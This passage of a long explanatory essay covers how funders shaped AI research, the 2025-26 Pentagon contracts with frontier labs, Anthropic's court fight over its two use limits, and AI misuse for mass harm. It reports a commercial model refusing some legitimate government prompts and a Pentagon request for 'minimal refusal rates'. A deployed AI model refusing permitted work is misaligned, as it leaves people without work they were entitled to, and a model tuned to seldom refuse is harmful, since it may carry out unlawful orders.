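The 79% applies only to papers that patents cited, which are a minority of all papers and probably the more practical ones. Many companies also patent things they never build. Kalluri and colleagues define human data broadly enough to include images of offices and roads, and detecting human bodies has uses other than surveillance, such as making cars brake for pedestrians. Still, the study is convincing evidence that computer vision research has focused more on people over time and that developers of surveillance technology use this research.

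Kalluri and colleagues' study of surveillance patents is weak evidence about funders. They compared institutions, countries and subfields, and found that for 74% of institutions and 83% of countries, most of the papers cited in patents were cited in surveillance patents. They take this as proof that surveillance is normal throughout the field and not the work of a few rogue laboratories. But if the pattern is nearly the same everywhere, it is hard to attribute it to any one sponsor. DARPA did ask for cameras that recognise human actions in 2010, just before "action" and "person" became typical title words. But phones and social networks were filling the internet with pictures of people at the same time, and researchers would probably have used those pictures anyway.

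### From patient money to yearly scores

The Pentagon's influence is clearer in how researchers measure success. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Senior academics remembered a small community living on "patient money" from DARPA, which did not require deliverables or even a statement of work. Researchers presented small demonstrations, which colleagues judged by whether any machine had done such a thing before.

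Benchmarks replaced this arrangement. In a benchmark, every team attempts the same task, trains its system on the same data and is scored on separate test data, and a public table ranks the results. The 1970s speech project that ended in a dispute over testing shows why a funder would want this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) dates DARPA's adoption of the method to the late 1980s, and argues that the agency had enough authority and money to make it the norm across AI. One of the interviewees put the decisive change later, under Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up Tether's attitude as "show me the metrics", with new measurements every year.

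Memories of events from decades ago are unreliable, and these dates are more than ten years apart. Publication records support the earlier one. In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) sorted language-research papers from 1980 to 2008 by topic and tracked how authors moved among the topics. They identified four periods, including an early one that ended in 1988 and another defined by evaluations that the US government sponsored.

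DARPA did not do this alone. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives equal credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, since IBM supplied data and DARPA supplied sponsorship. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* traces the first benchmarks to the late 1950s. The field was also growing too large to rely on personal trust, so it might eventually have adopted common tests anyway. Still, a condition attached to grants must have sped up their adoption.

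The new tests favoured statistical methods over hand-written rules. Researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues disagreed sharply about whether this was good. Some thought funders had abandoned ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks, which remained out of favour until 2011. Others said the scores had brought people together and exposed elegant theories that did not work.

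In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson credits academic benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with starting the deep-learning revolution. He thinks researchers might have resisted deep learning for many more years without striking results on a test that everyone understood. DARPA had therefore helped create the conditions in which deep learning won, even though Pentagon officials continued to distrust it for most of the 2010s. This was a large influence on the field that nobody at the agency can have planned.

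Benchmarking may have reduced the variety of methods in AI. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue from interviews and computational analysis that it left the field dependent on deep learning. That approach reliably improves with more data and computing power, which suits a contest for the highest score. According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they partly blame narrow tests for the rapid disappearance of rival methods after about 2014. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) finds that machine-learning papers still tend to rely on benchmark scores, even at conference sessions devoted to practical applications, where a score is little evidence of whether a system helps anyone.

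### Company ties and stated values

Critics of corporate funding often cite *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), which examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Half were from 2008 and 2009, and half from 2018 and 2019. Six researchers annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and identified 59 values, meaning qualities that the papers presented as desirable.

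| What Birhane and colleagues looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance presented as a value | 96% |
| Generalisation, or working well on new data | 89% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| No mention of any need in society | 68% |
| Some justified connection to such a need | 15% |
| No mention of possible harm | 98% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Over the same decade, the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45% to 79%, and the share with ties to the largest technology companies more than tripled, to 66%. Birhane and colleagues argue that the field defines performance and efficiency in ways that help those who already have power. A test that rewards using enormous datasets, for example, benefits companies that own them.

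Birhane and colleagues write only that the two findings are "consistent" with each other. They leave comparisons between the two periods to future work, so they do not show that the values changed as companies moved in, or that companies brought these values with them. A paper about a faster algorithm would probably praise speed whoever paid for it, so a good test would compare the values of company-funded papers with those of other papers on the same topics. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), which uses software to find values in a much wider range of papers, still lists the link with funding as something to study next.

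### Tools, computers and staff

Companies can steer research without funding grants, because they give away the tools. Gururaja and colleagues describe software as "implicit funding". Researchers once wrote their own programs for each project, but most now use a few shared packages, such as PyTorch, which Meta created. They also start from the same models. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the main archive of language research cited BERT, a language model from Google. Students who once needed six months to get started now need a few weeks. But somebody else has already made most of the design decisions, and an idea that doesn't fit the standard tools now takes relatively more effort to try.

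The largest models cost too much for universities to build, and researchers can often use them only through a company's online service. One interviewee from industry compared them to the particle collider at CERN, which physicists also share. This comparison is too generous to the companies, because governments own CERN and physicists have a say in how it works. Most of the interviewees doubted that experiments on a model with hidden workings were good science.

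*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) analysed the text of AI preprints and found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, ethical and social questions, and uses in health. This fits the claim that funders steered research well, although companies may also have hired people who already preferred deep learning. Even then, hiring would still matter, because it took specialists from universities and gave them much bigger computers.

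### Citations and secrecy

Companies directly fund a smaller share of AI papers than critics might expect, according to the best recent figures. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the funders each paper acknowledged. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers between 2018 and 2022.

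| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Share of references to the ten most-cited fields | Average age of cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 77% | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 75% | 4.92 years |
| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 72% | 5.03 years |

Company-funded papers attract more citations, perhaps because companies back better work, release widely cited tools or hire famous people. But funding explains little of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and interpret it as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

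The claim that company research is especially insular is also weak. Company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than expected from other papers' citation patterns, but by the same measure, publicly funded papers and papers with no stated funder favour their own group even more. The differences in topic and in the age of cited work are real but small.

Acknowledgements miss much of the influence because they leave out free computing time, past jobs and anything the authors forgot or preferred not to mention. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that only one paper in five disclosed any tie to industry. After a search for undisclosed ties, including those of reviewers and editors, only one in five seemed likely to be fully independent. Papers with industry ties also concentrated on certain topics. AI conferences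 may be better or worse, but a count based on acknowledgements is certainly a minimum.

Accepting funding does not always stop researchers from criticising its source. William Agnew, one of Birhane's co-authors, held a graduate fellowship from the Pentagon, and Gururaja acknowledges military funding in the paper that criticises it. Both worked at universities. Companies can exert more direct control over results they own. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the fall in company-funded conference papers after 2020 reflects a move to other outlets. OpenAI, for instance, released its GPT-4 report on its own website without needing approval from outside reviewers.

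Companies have also become less open about the models themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, were much more open than those that sell to consumers, so commercial money doesn't always lead to secrecy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. According to the index, they want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top.

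### What would researchers have built otherwise?

Most of these studies can show that certain funders are associated with certain topics, or what an agency wrote that it wanted, but not what the same people would have built with different funding. Showing that would require comparing researchers who are alike in everything except their funding.

An Air Force programme for small businesses ran two kinds of competition at the same time: conventional ones, in which officials specified the product, and open ones, in which firms proposed their own ideas. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an award, who should be much alike apart from the money. Winning an open competition led to more patents, more venture capital and more military contracts for the new technology. Winning a conventional one had no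 positive effect on new technology, but it did tie firms more closely to the programme. The study covers small firms in many fields, so it is not direct evidence about university AI. Its results suggest that a funder who dictates the product may get little that is new, which was also DARPA's experience with its autonomous land vehicle in the 1980s.

The closest available comparison for Cold War AI is Japan, where a civilian ministry funded the Fifth Generation project. The project's approach was closely related to the expert systems that DARPA backed, although the two choices were not independent, because DARPA was partly reacting to Japan. Still, it seems likely that both governments were backing ideas that leading researchers then believed in, and that civilian money would have produced similar ideas in the United States, though fewer of them and more slowly. The case that military funders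 changed what was built is stronger for applications, because it is hard to imagine a civilian agency ordering a planning aid for an aircraft carrier's battle group. It is strongest for the benchmarks of the late 1980s, which also changed how civilian researchers worked.

In the deep-learning years, influence shifted from the Pentagon towards companies. Academic benchmarks had already shown that neural networks worked, so companies were not responsible for the choice of method, but they invested so heavily in it that little else could compete. The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that other methods would have improved similarly with the same investment and rewards. He points out that earlier techniques had also reached human-level performance on tasks such as recognising faces and fingerprints once researchers had a shared challenge to work on.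 His argument is speculative, and deep learning may have had advantages that no budget could have given other methods. But nobody funded those methods on a comparable scale, so their failure to keep up is poor evidence that they were worse.

Corporate influence is probably greater now than ever, but there is less evidence about it. Birhane's sample of papers ends in 2019, the surveillance study's in 2020, and Gnewuch and Ruas's in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Since then, frontier labs have done more of their work in private. The word "steering" also fits less well when the same company funds and builds the technology, since it can simply decide what to make. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has lost its doubts about methods that its officials recently considered too fragile to use. By 2024, its fellowship calls were presenting AI as important to applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials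 science, and whole research topics depended on those methods.

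## How do AI companies and armed forces depend on each other today?

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier labs (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) to build on methods that its officials had distrusted until recently. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small sum for companies of this size.

The armed forces depend on AI companies because nobody else makes the best models. The companies depend less on military money than on the goodwill of the government, which can help or hurt the rest of their business. Anthropic learned how much that goodwill matters in February 2026, when it refused to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its model, Claude.

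### The contracts of July 2025

At first the public knew little about the agreements beyond their value. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop AI "workflows" for national security missions. The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, points out that the government does not have to disclose such deals on its public spending website. The news site The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

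The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that four AI companies agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon, for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The companies would give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief officials on what future models might do, and help shape the department's AI strategy. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its own plans for adopting AI. Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies would join officials in simulated crises.

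A supplier that advises on strategy helps decide what its customer will want next. The labs also agreed to forecast the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that the labs' forecasts tend to stress risks that suit them, such as an arms race. The Pentagon can reasonably answer that only the labs know what they are about to release, but it could still pay independent specialists to check what the labs tell it.

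Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, said that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. The published clauses mention autonomous systems and intelligence analysis, but they do not show engineers choosing targets. Stronger support for her claim came in March 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets.

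Two of the four companies had once ruled out such work. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reports that OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it quietly removed the words from its policy. Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons, after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. It dropped that promise in February 2025, along with a similar one about surveillance. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies which share their values should help them protect national security. The argument is serious, and many people who dislike the new policy would accept it in a war they thought just. But Google signed its Pentagon agreement five months later, so it appears to have kept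 the pledge only until doing so would have lost it business.

### The two limits

Anthropic's military business was further along than its rivals'. Most of what follows comes from undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, where it was available through the data-analysis company Palantir.

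Anthropic already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, and in the negotiations it gave up most of its remaining restrictions. It kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic justified the two limits differently. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough when a mistake could kill people. A better model might remove this objection. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that legislators never considered. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) gives an example from Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology. American agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and an AI system that analysed enough of it could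 in effect put the whole population under surveillance, even if the agencies kept a promise to obey the law.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading that contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

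An American raid in Venezuela that same month worsened relations. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January, reportedly with some help from Claude. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive later questioned this use of the model. Anthropic denied raising concerns about the operation, and Amodei told officials that the company had no objection.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile,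 since the first treated Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the second treated it as essential to them.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

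### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the armed forces fight, because they are elected and answerable for it, and Amodei is not. Commanders cannot plan an operation if a supplier may decide halfway through that it counts as "autonomous warfare". Officials told Axios that it was unworkable to argue with Anthropic over individual cases. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits at a meeting in December, but that the Pentagon would have to telephone for permission in real time.

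The government's case is also stronger because an AI model may refuse a task based on principles its maker trained into it, whereas a missile maker's political opinions do not affect where the missile lands. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, that a supplier of critical technology creates real uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. An early analysis in Lawfare argued that the designation was unlawful but acknowledged that Claude posed concerns about reliability.

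Anthropic replied that it had never claimed a say over operations. It said it wanted to sell a product with two restrictions, stated in advance, and the Pentagon could buy another product if it disliked them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could simply have stopped buying Claude. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Dunbar also said the government usually reserves the supply-risk label for companies from hostile countries.

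The argument about democratic control is a strong reason for the Pentagon not to depend on Claude. It is a much weaker reason for the order barring unrelated businesses from dealing with Anthropic. Most of the litigation concerned the difference between declining to buy a product and punishing the company that makes it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Congress wrote the first in 2010 for cases where an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a sensitive system. The second, from 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Cases under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

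The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The government's case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. The evidence did not support this. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot see the questions soldiers type, change the model or switch it off. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

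The remaining issue was trust. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic adopted an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also noted that the government had kept working with the company it had portrayed as a saboteur. In April, officials discussed uses for Anthropic's new cybersecurity model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

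On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026, No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin had considered one such case and thought it innocent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, which declined some prompts, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

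Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's central sentence, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas therefore accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but did not treat them as relevant. In response to evidence that the company has no remote switch, he reasoned that the Pentagon would still have to keep trusting Anthropic, because armed forces need new versions of a model and Anthropic shapes each one in training.

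The judges then rejected the free speech claim, in reasoning that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a contract in 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon acted only after he rejected the contract term. This timeline is persuasive about what set off the designation, but it is harder to reconcile with the memorandum in which Michael treated the company's statements to the press as a separate reason.

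Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind. A company that openly enforces its contract is not doing that. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the same concern. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had filed a brief for Anthropic, and its members have an obvious interest in keeping the right to set terms. But officials could use the majority's rule against almost any software supplier, because most of them restrict how customers may use their products.

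The two rulings are partly compatible. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to exclude Claude from its systems. But the courts disagreed about whether officials had retaliated against speech, even though they looked at largely the same events.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels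 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling removed the wider ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes some of the contract's wording. The company amended the section on surveillance a few days later. Google signed in late April. Its contract is not public, so the right-hand column below relies on what The Information, a technology news site, reported at the time.

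| Question | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| What may the Pentagon do? | Anything lawful | Anything lawful |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | The system is not intended for mass surveillance without suitable human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them on its own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The system is not intended for them without suitable human oversight |
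| Who controls the safety settings? | OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards | Google must help to adjust its filters when the government asks |
| Can the company veto a lawful operation? | OpenAI has published no such right | No, and the contract rules it out |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than it appears, because it applies only where existing law or policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* makes the same comparison with Anthropic, which wanted bans that would hold even if the government considered a use legal. OpenAI's amended clause on surveillance is stronger, because it also covers tracking people through data the government has bought, the loophole Jain had described. Google's terms are the loosest of the three. Declaring that a system is "not intended" for a use is more like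 a statement of purpose than a prohibition, and Google can enforce little because it must loosen its filters on request.

OpenAI's real protection, if it works, is technical. It provides its models only through the cloud, which keeps them off drones and other devices that may lack an internet connection. It also runs classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic had stricter written terms but less control, since it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played any part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

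The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic as a risk because it could influence how its product behaved. But OpenAI can update its safeguards while the Pentagon is using the model, so it seems to have at least as much power to interrupt an operation. The difference that mattered to the Pentagon was that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had agreed to let it use the model for all lawful purposes. An official who came to distrust OpenAI could now make the same argument against it.

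The Pentagon had also tried to obtain a more compliant model. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, shows that OpenAI agreed to an update with the same version number. OpenAI says that the version with the clause was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

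The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed version, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A draft could plausibly have been included by mistake in a release of hundreds of pages, but the lawyer's reversal makes it hard to be sure. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon wanted the clause. A customer can have innocent reasons for wanting one, as the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control shows, but a model that seldom refuses is also less likely to hinder someone with an unlawful order.

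OpenAI's February agreement has a section on "System Oversight", but every word of it is blacked out in the papers. The Google and xAI papers have no such section, though the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for work on classified networks, which may include one.

### Eight suppliers instead of one

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with a much larger group of companies. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a young company that develops open models. Oracle brought the total to eight. The stated aim was to build an "AI-first fighting force", and the companies accepted "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first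 fighting force* assumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but Google's reported terms suggest that the details vary.

Staff without access to secret networks use GenAI.mil. The Pentagon opened the portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of about three million, and later added products from xAI and OpenAI. Most of the tasks are ordinary office work such as summarising documents, but regular use also gets the armed forces used to these products and gives each company a reason to remain a supplier.

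Having more suppliers strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. In February it had one frontier model on its classified systems and was threatening the company that made it. By May it could make eight companies compete with each other. Any company that now insists on a limit knows that seven others are ready to take its place, which is the replaceability argument applied to companies.

### What each side needs

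The armed forces need AI companies' models, engineers who can make them work, and speed. Very few people in uniform could repair or retrain a frontier model. Under the February agreement, OpenAI engineers can work inside military commands, including those in a theatre of war. Military leaders credit Project Maven with greatly shortening the time it takes to find and strike a target, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The January strategy also called for more experiments and fewer bureaucratic obstacles, the trade publication GovConWire reports.

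The military's reliance on Claude shows how quickly this dependence forms. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security but gave his department up to six months to stop using its products. Central Command used Claude against Iran within that period, which did not necessarily break his order. But it suggests that commanders had no equally good replacement ready at the start of the war.

AI companies value military contracts partly because they may lead to more government business. The supercomputers and data centres that the Pentagon wants would be valuable business for Nvidia and the cloud companies, if Congress approves the money. Even firms that earn little from defence need the federal government, which decides which chips Nvidia may export and has a large say over where data centres can be built and how they get electricity. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners stood alongside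 Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.

The government can also do great damage to an AI company. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the Pentagon had ever agreed to pay it. Most of the danger came from the ban on other companies doing business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, and both sell to the Pentagon. Hegseth's announcement, read literally, would have forced them to choose between the armed forces and a company they partly own.

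Money and personal ties also connect some AI companies to President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political fund that supports Trump. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei complained that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, which has invested in both SpaceX and Reflection. These ties give the companies' rivals and the public a reason to doubt that contracts were awarded on merit alone, but they don't prove that donations or investments decided who received one. OpenAI and SpaceX would have been obvious candidates anyway.

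The movement of staff between AI companies and the armed forces is easier to document. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024, and later that year hired Palantir's head of information security, Dane Stuckey. In June 2025 the US Army made senior technologists from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels. Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, was once an executive at Uber. Such people bring knowledge that each side badly lacks, but they also make it less likely that anyone involved in a purchase will ask whether the armed forces should buy the system at all.

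In *Palantir, OpenAI und Google*, published in the German magazine Surplus, Seng (2026) argues that this mutual dependence moves power from the state to a handful of companies. That seems right about knowledge, since the Pentagon increasingly relies on its suppliers to tell it what AI can do and how dangerous it is. But the Anthropic dispute is evidence against the broader claim, because the state punished a leading company within days and replaced it within months. The companies are powerful as a group, but so far they have competed too keenly for the Pentagon's favour to use that power together.

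### China, Israel and Europe

China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which President Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, industry and staff. A 2017 law also obliges organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. In practice the armed forces often have to buy AI from companies, as the Pentagon does. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and found that most suppliers were private technology companies, many of them young. Chinese military researchers have also built on Meta's Llama, an American model whose weights anyone could download. Not every Chinese lab is a branch of the army, but a Chinese company that objected to a military use would have far less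 protection than Anthropic, and none is known to have taken the defence ministry to court.

Israel's armed forces depend heavily on American companies. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Guardian then revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and in September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from the unit. Microsoft was enforcing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians, but it did so only after journalists had told it about the recordings, and against a foreign customer that had no power to designate it a security risk.

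European governments worry about depending, as Israel does, on suppliers subject to another country's laws and politics, and they have begun to favour European companies. Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, raised €600 million in June 2025 in a round led by the investment firm of Daniel Ek, the Spotify founder who chairs Helsing's board. The French armed forces have turned to Mistral, a Paris lab, for language models that they can run on French-controlled machines. When a model runs on the customer's own computers, its maker also finds it harder to monitor or restrict how the customer uses it.

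## How could individuals or small groups use strong AI to kill many people?

A terrorist who wants a model's help may need only a downloaded copy, or an account with a frontier lab and a convincing story.

Small groups that wanted to kill with germs have mostly lacked the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried biological weapons in the early 1990s and killed nobody with them. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. The fear is that strong AI could give such a group, or one angry person, the expert help that Aum lacked.

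### The forecasts of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was an early attempt to survey the whole danger. Its 26 authors included Yampolskiy and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They predicted three effects. Existing threats would expand, because AI would do work that used to take skilled people, so more attackers could reach more targets more often. New threats would appear, some of them aimed at flaws in the defenders' own AI systems. Attacks would also become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

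*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) looked only about five years ahead, and its forecasts about crime have held up well. It predicted that AI would let fraudsters deceive many people as convincingly as they could once deceive a few, and that criminals would imitate voices. In 2024 fraudsters used a video meeting full of fake colleagues to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Automated hacking also arrived, though it took closer to seven years than five.

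The forecasts about physical attacks have been less accurate, at least for private attackers. Terrorists have not released swarms of thousands of tiny drones or made driverless cars crash. The prediction about tracing attackers is half right. A criminal who uses a company's online model leaves the company a record of every request, while one who runs a downloaded model does not.

The summary of the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues does not mention biological weapons, which now dominate the discussion. The omission is understandable, since no chatbot at the time could have given useful laboratory advice. The report also leaves open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, and the answer is probably different for software than for disease.

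### One person in ten million

A simple calculation shows why even rare malice could matter:

Expected attacks = users × share intent on mass harm × each one's chance of success

Suppose that a billion people use AI and that one in ten million of them, or 100 people in total, is intent on mass harm. If each has a 0.01% chance of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. If AI raises each person's chance to 1%, the expected number rises to 1. If the 100 people act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1% to about 63%.

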